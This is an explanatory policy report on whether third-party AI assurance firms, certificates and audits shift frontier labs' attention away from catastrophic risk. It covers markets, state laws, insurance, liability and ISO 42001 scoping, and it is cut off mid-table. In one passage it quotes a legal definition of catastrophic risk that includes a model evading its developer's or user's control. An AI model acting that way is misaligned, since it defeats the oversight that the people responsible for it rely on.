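# How third-party AI assurance firms shape what AI labs treat as safety

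## What AI assurance firms sell and what question their growth raises

AI assurance is the business of checking AI systems, and the organisations that build them, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. A bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot, for example, cannot see how the lab behind it trains models or guards data, but an outside firm can inspect the lab and sign a statement of what it found. The labs that build the most capable ("frontier") models buy such statements in several forms from accountants, certification bodies and small research groups. Many of these forms come from older trades, chiefly financial audit and information security, which were not created to deal with software that might help someone build a weapon. This raises the question of whether buying assurance draws a lab's attention away from the worst outcomes or gives the lab checks it would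 otherwise lack.

### Five terms and one imaginary lab

Take an imaginary lab, Larkspur, which trains large language models and sells access to them.

Before it releases a new model, Larkspur pays a research group to find out whether the model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The group gives the model tasks, scores its answers and reports the scores. This is an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluation need not end in a pass or a fail, so somebody still has to decide what score is too high.

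Larkspur has also publicly promised to run such tests before every release. Its board hires an auditor to check whether staff keep the promise. The auditor pulls the records of the last six releases, compares the dates and interviews the people who signed off. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The term is broad and includes attestation and certification, which are both audits that end in a document of a fixed kind.

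Larkspur gets the attestation because a bank's purchasing department wants a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company says it has over matters such as access to customer data. Larkspur describes its controls and the accountant tests them. Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, explains the logic of such work in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), starting from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. In an attestation engagement, another party, often the company itself, does the measuring and the practitioner gives an opinion on the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner also does the measuring. The opinion can give "reasonable" assurance, which is a positive conclusion, or the weaker "limited" assurance, which means only that nothing came to the practitioner's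 attention to suggest a material error. The claim also has to be specific. An auditor can check whether a hiring system's selection rates stay within a stated tolerance across groups, but Brown points out that nobody can audit "the system is fair", and the same is true of "the model is safe".

Next, a government tender calls for ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to run an activity. A certification body examines Larkspur's management system, finds that it conforms to the standard and issues a certificate, a process called certification. The certificate is evidence that Larkspur has a conforming management system but, as Brown stresses, not of how any particular model behaves.

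Accreditation is the only item on the list that Larkspur cannot buy, because it is the certification body that seeks it. A national body, which in Britain is UKAS, grants accreditation after checking the certification body's competence and impartiality. This system already exists for ISO 42001 but mostly not for AI assurance as a whole. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms in general and judged the market too immature to get the full benefit.

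Each of these purchases has a scope, meaning the products, sites, activities and risks it covers. Larkspur could hold a clean SOC 2 report on its chatbot and a valid ISO 42001 certificate in the same month that the virus evaluation produces alarming scores, and all three documents would be correct because their scopes differ.

The industry calls its work "third-party" assurance, but Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. They call an auditor whom the lab hires and pays a second party, a definition that covers almost every firm in this market.

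### Who sells preparation and who sells verdicts

AI assurance firms differ most in whether they help a lab prepare for an audit or judge the lab themselves. Some firms help it write policies, train staff, collect evidence and close gaps before the auditor arrives. Others issue an opinion, certificate or finding that the lab can show to outside parties.

| Kind of supplier | Examples | Preparation | Verdicts |
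|---|---|---|---|
| Certification bodies | BSI (Britain's national standards body), Schellman (a US firm) | Training courses | Certificates; at BSI also tests of algorithms and datasets |
| Accounting firms | The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC), Schellman again | Advice, within independence rules | SOC 2 and other attestation reports; audits that regulators require |
| Algorithm auditors | BABL AI | Training for auditors | Audits of particular systems |
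| Insurance-linked firms | AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) | A standard to build towards, AIUC-1 | Certification against that standard, with insurance tied to it |
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Little | Test results and written findings on severe risks, usually without a pass or fail |
| Compliance software companies | Vanta | Tools that gather evidence for an audit | None |

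The line matters because a firm that helped build a system has a reason to find it sound. International rules forbid certification bodies from consulting on management systems, and accountants have their own independence rules. Newer suppliers are subject to far fewer such rules. In *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* (June 2026), the trade association techUK still described a field with no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

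Even firms that sell only verdicts tend to give some advice, and advice written for a client goes some way towards preparing it for assessment. A group of UK regulators found that larger providers tend to offer audits of a system's whole lifecycle with recommendations written for the client, while smaller ones tend towards hands-off audits of governance.

A firm's type also doesn't determine what it examines. BSI certifies management systems, but its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service assesses algorithms, models and data directly, using an ISO standard on measuring bias. The service judges whether a system performs as intended and treats groups alike, which is quite different from judging whether it could help someone make a virus.

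### How large the market is, and how little of it serves frontier labs

The best official count of AI assurance firms is for the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in). The estimate comes from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) date to May 2024 in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. It covers only commercial suppliers, not non-profits or universities.

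Only 84 of the 524 companies, or 16%, were specialised AI assurance companies. Most of them were small, and together they accounted for £0.36 billion of the value. Another 182 were diversified firms. The remaining 258, nearly half, were AI developers (225) and companies that do in-house assurance for AI they have adopted (33). The headline figure therefore covers assurance as an activity, much of which is companies checking AI that they or their peers built. The UK government's roadmap accordingly calls third-party firms a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also gives two counts, "over 524 companies" in the foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, and doesn't explain the difference. DSIT put London's share of suppliers at anywhere from 47% to 69%, which suggests that the underlying data on individual firms are patchy.

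Growth figures are even less reliable. DSIT counted 17 specialised companies in 2023 and 84 in 2024, though a more thorough search may explain some of the increase. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years. The roadmap's projection of £18.8 billion for the same year assumes instead that barriers to AI adoption come down. Karner and colleagues cite a modelled forecast of $276 billion for the world market in 2030, which deserves little weight. It is around two hundred times the British figure for 2024, though the two do not measure quite the same thing. Nobody seems to have replaced that 2024 estimate, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, still relies on it in a June 2026 announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust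 in AI*. For the related market in AI security, the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* has more recent counts, with 66 British providers in a 2025 study and 111 in a 2026 one.

None of these sources gives a figure for sales to frontier labs, but the available evidence suggests that the share is small. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the specialised firms' key customers. There are also very few potential frontier clients. California's law on frontier AI applies its fullest duties to "large frontier developers", companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only one from public information, OpenAI. The number has probably risen since, but even a dozen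 such clients would be a very small part of the assurance market.

Evidence from another sector supports this. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from British defence and security bodies and their suppliers, and found that organisations with strong technical staff did most of their assurance in-house, buying outside tools only for some specialist tasks. Frontier labs know their own models better than any supplier does, so the same pattern plausibly applies to them, except where they need the assessment to come from an outsider.

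The market's standards and habits therefore form around the needs of banks and drug companies, and an AI lab that enters the market buys services shaped by those needs. Market size is also a poor guide to how much checking for severe risks takes place, since the British count would leave out a non-profit such as METR even if it were British.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Three US states now define "catastrophic risk" in law, in nearly the same words. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful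 human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted this definition when it amended its RAISE Act, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. It went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes as a common regulatory template.

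The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. It also excludes slow or scattered damage. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of a million users one at a time would do great harm without creating a catastrophic risk under the definition.

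### Three tests

The worry about assurance bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The growth of AI assurance raises the question of whether it narrows what gets checked. This happens when a risk that somebody would have examined goes unexamined because a certificate exists, for instance when Larkspur answers a question about its unreleased models with a certificate for its public ones, and the questioner stops asking. A certificate's limits alone don't prove narrowing, because every check has limits. The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed about AI assurance in general, not frontier labs, disagreed about standards. Some wanted standards because they make an assurer's task clear and consistent, while others had found that standards constrain both the process and its results.

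The growth of AI assurance firms raises the question of whether assurance work takes staff and money from work on catastrophic risk, which this report calls displacement. Displacement occurs if Larkspur pulls two engineers off its virus evaluation to write up access controls for an auditor, but not if it hires four compliance officers with money from its sales budget. Both cases end in a certificate, so an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing what the staff would otherwise have done.

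The growth of AI assurance firms raises the question of whether they change what labs call safety. The term is already broad. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier labs to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and catastrophic risk is only part of that list. The broad meaning is fine unless a lab answers a question about one part, such as weapons, with evidence about another, such as the protection of customer data.

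### The case that assurance helps

Many people who work on severe risks want more auditing. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, make the case for it, though their paper says that not every author endorses every claim. They argue that outsiders bring expertise and scepticism that an internal team may lack. Release deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, while an independent auditor is not bound by the same deadline. A lab that expects a review may invest in safeguards sooner, and auditors who see several labs can carry good practice from one to the next. The paper defends a demanding form of auditing and warns that it could decay into a "checkbox exercise". Its clearest example of outside testing that led labs to fix problems before release comes from government institutes in Britain and the United States, which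 supports outside scrutiny but is weaker evidence for the commercial products in the table above.

Those products may be easier to justify by the more modest claim that they produce records a safety audit needs. Anyone who checks a lab for catastrophic risk has to know which models exist, who approved each release, who can copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what happened after the last incident. A lab can't supply this information without records, and the work of getting a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate produces records of this general kind. Legislators seem to agree that such controls matter. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and how their internal governance makes sure that staff follow the framework. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*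 requires the auditor's report to include a detailed assessment of internal controls. Brown, whose firm sells audits, also treats governance certificates and technical assurance of systems as complementary.

This argument applies only to the extent that the records customers pay for cover what matters in a catastrophe. If Larkspur runs one access system for the whole company, the accountant who tests it for the bank is also testing part of what protects the weights. But if the research cluster has a separate system that the report doesn't cover, the bank gets its assurance and the weights are no safer.

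## Why labs pay for assurance: customers, liability and insurance

The records Larkspur keeps, and the systems it keeps them for, depend a good deal on who asks for them. No US state yet requires a frontier lab to hire an auditor, and the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028. American labs buy most of their assurance today because a customer, a lawyer or an insurer wants it.

### From a questionnaire to a certificate

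Suppose a bank wants to put Larkspur's model behind its customer-service chat. Before the bank signs, its security team sends Larkspur a questionnaire, as it would to any software supplier. These questionnaires used to cover passwords and backups, and now they also cover AI. In *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, BDO, an accounting firm that sells ISO 42001 work, says customers usually worry about where the models come from, how the supplier validated them, and whether customer data went into training, and it offers the certificate as a way to address those worries. This is a sales page, so it shows how firms sell the certificate but not how well it works.

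With a certificate, Larkspur does the work once instead of answering the same question by hand for a thousand customers who each word it differently. The bank can't check Larkspur's own answers, but a certificate gives it an outsider's finding to keep on file. The bank can look the certificate up, because the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, keeps a public registry. Its *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) include ISO 42001. The certificate also helps protect the bank's security officer from blame, since choosing a certified supplier is easy to defend if something later goes wrong. Once enough buyers reason like this, they ask suppliers whether they have ISO 42001 instead of how they manage AI risk, and a supplier without it has to explain why.

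Frontier labs have responded by getting certified. CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis), a think tank, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the certificate's holders, along with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. It says the certificate is valuable to "nervous corporate customers" but can't guarantee accurate answers or rule out misuse. Anthropic lists its certification alongside its pre-deployment testing and describes accredited certificates as "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. The sales pitch is that assurance removes an obstacle to buying AI. When KPMG Canada announced its own certificate, it cited a survey in which 82% of Canadian business leaders said that concerns about data security, privacy and risk were making them pause or slow parts of their AI strategy. One of its partners added that leaders with better oversight "can move faster".

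A certificate that reassures customers is worth a lot to a lab. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety, and it depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for a large part of its revenue, as *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported from the company's filing for a stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a certificate helps to keep one large account, it earns back its cost many times over. The number of contracts that depend on one is not public, so the size of this incentive is a guess, though it fairly clearly encourages labs to pay for assurance.

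Three sources on what buyers ask about don't mention weapons help or loss of control. BDO's list covers where models come from, how suppliers validate them and what happens to customers' data. KPMG's survey covers data security, privacy and risk in general. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the obstacles to adoption. This makes sense from the bank's side, because it would suffer more than almost anybody if Larkspur leaked account data. An epidemic that Larkspur's model helped someone start would hurt the bank along with everyone else, so the bank has no special reason to pay for preventing one.

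Customer demand also affects the scope of certification. BDO observes that companies certify the AI services "most relevant to stakeholders", sometimes starting with a core set and adding others later, and that only some include their internal use of AI. An unreleased model has no customers to ask about it, so procurement gives labs a good reason to get certified but hardly any reason to include the research cluster. Leaving the cluster out doesn't narrow customers' scrutiny, though, because the bank would never have examined it anyway.

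### Reasonable care and the laws that reward a framework

If someone injured by Larkspur's chatbot sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether Larkspur took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible company would have taken. The test is vague, and a jury that knows about the injury may find every missing precaution obvious. Defence lawyers therefore like to point to a standard that existed before the accident. Larkspur might show that it followed ISO 42001, or the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. A certificate from an outsider is better evidence that Larkspur followed the standard than Larkspur's own word.

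Meeting an industry standard is still only evidence of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most of the trade did without them. A court could likewise find that the whole AI industry's standard was too low. In a lawsuit over what a model did, a certificate for a management system is also less direct evidence, because it covers how the lab manages its work rather than the model itself.

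Some state legislators have tried to make the protection firmer. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for important decisions about people could have demonstrated that care with a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework. LawFuel, a legal news site, gives ISO 42001 as the alternative. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). A pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

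The replacement law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* welcomes clear rules in place of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks", a practice the old law might have encouraged. As of December 2026, Colorado has no defence in force based on NIST or ISO. The firm expects compliance teams to debate whether to keep the procedures they already adopted, so some of the demand for assurance that the old law created may remain.

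Texas does have such a defence, in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and it protects a company that discovers its own violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this "self-discovery". The company can discover the violation through somebody's feedback, through testing (including red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose), by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a company that relies on an internal review must also comply substantially with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework.

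The Texas act doesn't mention certificates, though vendors can easily make its defence sound like a reason to get one. A lab that finds the problem through internal review must also comply with a framework to use the defence, and the act leaves open whether ISO 42001 counts. A lab that finds the problem by attacking its own model doesn't need a framework.

The defence also protects against very little. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The act also bars penalties for systems that nobody has deployed yet. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) notes that the act prohibits only a few intentional harms, such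 as building a system meant to incite suicide or crime. A lab whose carelessness let a terrorist get help with a virus would have little to fear from the act, and so little use for its defence. More ambitious schemes have been proposed, such as California's SB 813, but for now the legal case for a certificate rests mostly on ordinary negligence law.

Lawyers also prepare for the lawsuits that people file. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and a group that includes privacy violations and misuse of personal data 10.2%. A lab that buys assurance with its litigation record in mind will buy it for these harms, which are all ordinary in the sense used here because they are costly but far from mass casualties.

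### What insurers exclude and what they still cover

Many insurers are currently trying to avoid covering AI-related losses at all, although they might seem the most likely private buyers of a check on severe risk, since they pay when things go badly.

Until recently, ordinary liability policies often covered AI because nothing in them excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer Berkley had already written a much broader exclusion.

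| Exclusion | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims from any use or development of AI, including claims over the company's own AI policies and procedures |

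Good paperwork may not help a lab get insurance if the insurer uses wording like that in the last row, which puts the lab's own AI policies among the things the insurer won't cover. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes absolute exclusions as removing all cover wherever AI use or development is involved, and that includes everything a company like Larkspur does.

It is harder to say how many policies now contain these exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents, draws on an analysis of over 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between 1 January and 21 April 2026. About 38% were exclusions of some kind, roughly double the number of extensions. Insurers filed around 40% of the generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay out when a loss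 is so large that it exhausts a company's ordinary cover. But filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it, and the association warns that insurers hold many in reserve. By the autumn, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a split market without a clear standard, while *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

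Some insurers do sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re began selling guarantees of AI performance in 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched liability cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that depends on Armilla's own assessment of the customer's model. AIUC ties insurance to certification against its standard, AIUC-1. Insurers have no common rule on what an applicant must show first. Experts cited by the Big “I” predict that insurers will distinguish between blanket exclusions and exclusions that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable" uses of AI.

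If they are right, insurance will become a direct reason to buy audits. Cyber insurance is a precedent. Fenwick describes how insurers first covered cyber losses under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, then sold separate cover. Cyber insurers now routinely ask applicants about controls such as multi-factor login before they quote a price. The precedent fits a company that deploys a chatbot better than it fits a frontier lab. Cyber insurers can learn which controls matter from thousands of past claims, but nobody has a claims history for engineered pandemics, and an insurer that can't price a risk can't say which audit would reduce it.

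The amount insurers can pay is also limited. Anthropic has disclosed that insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that it has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses), according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). It also warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig 2026), and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes reports. Companies have legal reasons to emphasize risks in such filings, but the settlement supports these warnings, because it was an ordinary harm by comparison and still exceeded Anthropic's cover.

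Insurance does not yet give frontier labs much reason to have anyone check for catastrophic risk. Policy proposals could change that, though some have a different aim. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, which would require assurance about whatever makes business customers hesitate to use it.

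### What lawyers say about audit reports

An audit that finds nothing wrong is useful to a lab in court, but one that finds problems is a written record that the lab knew about them. In advice to clients about the coming Illinois audits, Cooley says a lab can use them to demonstrate compliance, reassure regulators, customers and investors, and find weaknesses before they lead to enforcement or a lawsuit. It also warns that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators" by exposing poor governance, unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice, which are the things a good safety audit looks for. The findings may also become evidence in investigations and litigation.

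Cooley advises labs to keep consistent records of model evaluations, safety tests, risk assessments and incidents, and to review "the role of legal privilege in audit processes". In American law, privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a company usually loses it by showing the document to outsiders.

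Suppose an engineer at Larkspur notices that the team ran its virus evaluation on an earlier version of the model than the one it released. If she reports this in an ordinary email to her manager, a plaintiff can demand the email. If she instead tells Larkspur's lawyers during a practice audit they commissioned, Larkspur can try to withhold the lawyers' memo, but the plaintiff can still ask her under oath which version the team tested.

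The practice audit could do a lot of good, because Larkspur learns of the mistake and reruns the evaluation, and the formal auditor later finds a process that works. But a cautious lawyer might prefer to hear findings by phone, keep the written questions narrow, or leave out any recommendation that management hasn't agreed to follow, because a recommendation the lab ignored would look bad to a jury. The engineers who build the next model, and the next auditor, would then have less information. Cooley recommends none of this, and its advice to keep consistent records discourages it, since gaps in the records also look bad in court. The concern about lawyers is a prediction from incentives, not an observed effect at any lab.

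If it does happen, it plausibly affects severe risks most. When an audit finds that too many staff can see customer data, the lab can record the problem and apply a known fix at modest cost. But a finding that the model may help with weapons, and that nobody is sure the safeguards hold, can stay open for months, and during that time the lab's files contain evidence that it knew of the danger. The Illinois law partly remedies this by requiring the lab to give the audit report to the state and publish a redacted version. Privilege then offers little protection for the report itself, but it may still cover much of the preparation.

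### How much of a catastrophe a lab would pay for

Lawsuits and insurance both work by making a lab pay for the harm it causes, and a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Take a firm with assets *A* that could cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that lowers the probability of the loss by *d*. Assume that the firm has no insurance, that courts always make it pay for what it causes, and that it cares only about its average financial result. Then

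- society gains *d* × *L* from the precaution;
- the firm gains *d* × min(*L*, *A*), where min means the smaller of the two.

If the loss is smaller than the firm's assets, *A*, the two gains are equal and the firm has the right incentive. If the loss is larger, the firm ignores the part of the loss above *A*.

Suppose an AI lab called Larkspur has $50 billion in assets. A leak of customer data would cost $200 million, and better access controls would lower its probability by 2 percentage points. Those controls are worth 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million, both to society and to Larkspur.

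Now suppose an engineered epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, and a set of safeguards would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguards are worth 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion to society, but only 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million to Larkspur, or 5% as much. If they cost $100 million, Larkspur loses money by adopting them, even though their benefit to society is ten times their cost.

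Insurance doesn't easily close this gap, even if somebody will sell it. Suppose the epidemic has a 1% chance of happening. A policy that covered all of the damage would have to cost at least $10 billion for the insurer to break even. Without a policy, Larkspur's expected payout is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it has little financial reason to buy one. Shavell also concluded that firms that can't pay for the full harm have too little reason to insure against it.

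In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani and two co-authors (2026) doubt that common-law liability will suffice, partly because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. They propose a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier labs, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Pooling the labs' money would raise *A* in the calculation, though not to a trillion dollars, and would give each lab a financial reason to watch the others. Dattani and the co-authors have links to AIUC, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

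On the numbers above, Larkspur gains more from reducing catastrophic risk than from preventing the data leaks that customers worry about, even with its liability capped. The epidemic safeguards are worth $50 million to it and the access controls $4 million. The order would reverse only if the safeguards lowered the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.008 percentage points, or if they cost so much more than the access controls that Larkspur gained less from each dollar spent on them. So the cap explains why a lab may spend less on catastrophic risk than society would want, but it doesn't by itself explain why the lab would move money or people from that work to something else.

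The formula also leaves out several other reasons a lab has to prevent catastrophes. Its staff could die in the epidemic too, its managers may care about the victims, and a disaster could end the business whatever a court decided. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not to blame. Nobody can say how much these reasons add to a lab's stake in prevention.

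Customers can make the access controls worth more to the lab. Suppose the controls also earn Larkspur a certificate that brings in contracts worth $100 million in profit. The controls are now worth $104 million to the lab, against $50 million for the epidemic safeguards. If the same engineers can do only one of the two jobs this year, a lab that cares only about money will choose the controls. Without the cap, the safeguards would be worth the full $1 billion to the lab, and it would choose them instead. If it had enough engineers for both jobs, it could earn the certificate without taking anyone off the safeguards, even with the cap.

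## ISO 42001: how a lab is certified and what the certificate covers

Suppose the certificate behind those contracts is ISO 42001. The standard sets out which decisions Larkspur must make and record, but it lets Larkspur decide most of them, including which risks to refuse. The certificate would look the same whether Larkspur made help with weapons a central concern of its certified management system or covered it in two lines.

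How much room this leaves depends on the standard's exact wording. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), reproduces that wording unchanged.

### Where the lab draws the boundary

Larkspur first decides which part of its business to certify. The standard requires it to determine the "boundaries and applicability" of its management system and document them. Larkspur must consider its own circumstances and the needs of interested parties, such as customers and regulators, but it chooses which of those needs the system will address. It does not have to include model training, unreleased models or its staff's own use of AI.

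A narrow boundary also changes who is responsible. If Larkspur certifies only its API, the service through which customers' software uses its models, "organization" in the standard means only the API business, and "top management" means whoever runs it. The executive who accepts risks for the certified system may have no say over which models Larkspur trains.

The standard defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. That includes both the bank and the future victims of an epidemic, but only the bank sends questionnaires. One of the controls also requires Larkspur to consider its customers' expectations, which gives it a second reason to consider the bank's worries about data.

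The law can bring severe risks within the scope of certification. Larkspur's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which for a large developer in California include SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk. Larkspur could run its SB 53 framework inside the certified system, where the auditor would see it, or assign it to a separate team outside that system.

Climate change is the only global danger that ISO 42001 requires every applicant to consider by name. ISO's management system standards include a sentence requiring the organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it. ISO 42001 doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

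### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Larkspur next writes its risk criteria, the rules for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard requires these criteria but doesn't supply them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes this as the feature that sets ISO 42001 apart from the EU's AI Act, because the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

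Suppose Larkspur scores each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, multiplies the two, and acts on any risk that scores 12 or more. Many companies use a grid like this, though ISO 42001 doesn't prescribe one. A leak of customer data scores 3 × 4 = 12, so Larkspur has to act on it. Help with making a virus scores 5 × 1 = 5, so Larkspur can accept the risk. The $1 trillion epidemic in the earlier example would do 5,000 times as much damage as the $200 million leak, but their severity scores are 5 and 3.

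Larkspur could instead write that it won't release any model that might contribute to mass deaths, however unlikely, until it has shown that its safeguards work. The virus would then go to the top of the list. Both sets of criteria meet the standard's requirement to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. An auditor could still dispute the likelihood of 1, because the standard requires a "realistic likelihood" where one applies, and alarming scores on the virus evaluation would be good grounds for doing so. But the standard contains no threshold that the auditor could compare with Larkspur's 12.

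The AI system impact assessment is the requirement that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Larkspur must determine what its system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could do to individuals, groups and societies. This requirement is in the main body of the standard, so Larkspur can't exclude it the way it can exclude a control. Larkspur has also paid for a virus evaluation, so it would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee the misuse being tested for. A well-informed auditor could ask to see that misuse in the assessment and record a failure if it was missing. Certification bodies normally keep their audit reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether auditors do this.

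The assessment must consider the setting in which the company deploys the system, so it suits a product better than a model still in the research cluster. Its results feed into the risk assessment, where Larkspur applies its own criteria and its own management accepts whatever risk remains. The auditor can therefore make sure that Larkspur considered the virus, but has much less power over what Larkspur concluded.

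A lab that wants severe risks to appear in the records its auditor reviews can connect its frontier safety framework to its ordinary risk process. OpenAI has told the OECD that its company-wide framework for classifying AI risks draws on general principles, aligned with NIST's framework and the security standard ISO 27001, and on its preparedness framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. An auditor who examined a process like this would find dangerous capabilities among the risks it covers.

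### What the 38 controls require

Once Larkspur knows which risks it has to act on, it picks controls, which are measures that change a risk. It compares its choice with the 38 controls in Annex A of the standard to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs, and adds any necessary controls that aren't on the list. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding each one. Larkspur can exclude a control just because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary.

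The controls fall into nine groups. Secondary sources differ on how many are in each, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the following split.

| Group | Controls | What they require | Closest point to a severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A written AI policy and regular reviews of it | The policy can name severe risks |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Defined roles, and a way to report concerns | Staff can report a danger that managers ignore |
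| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff | The records can include the model weights |
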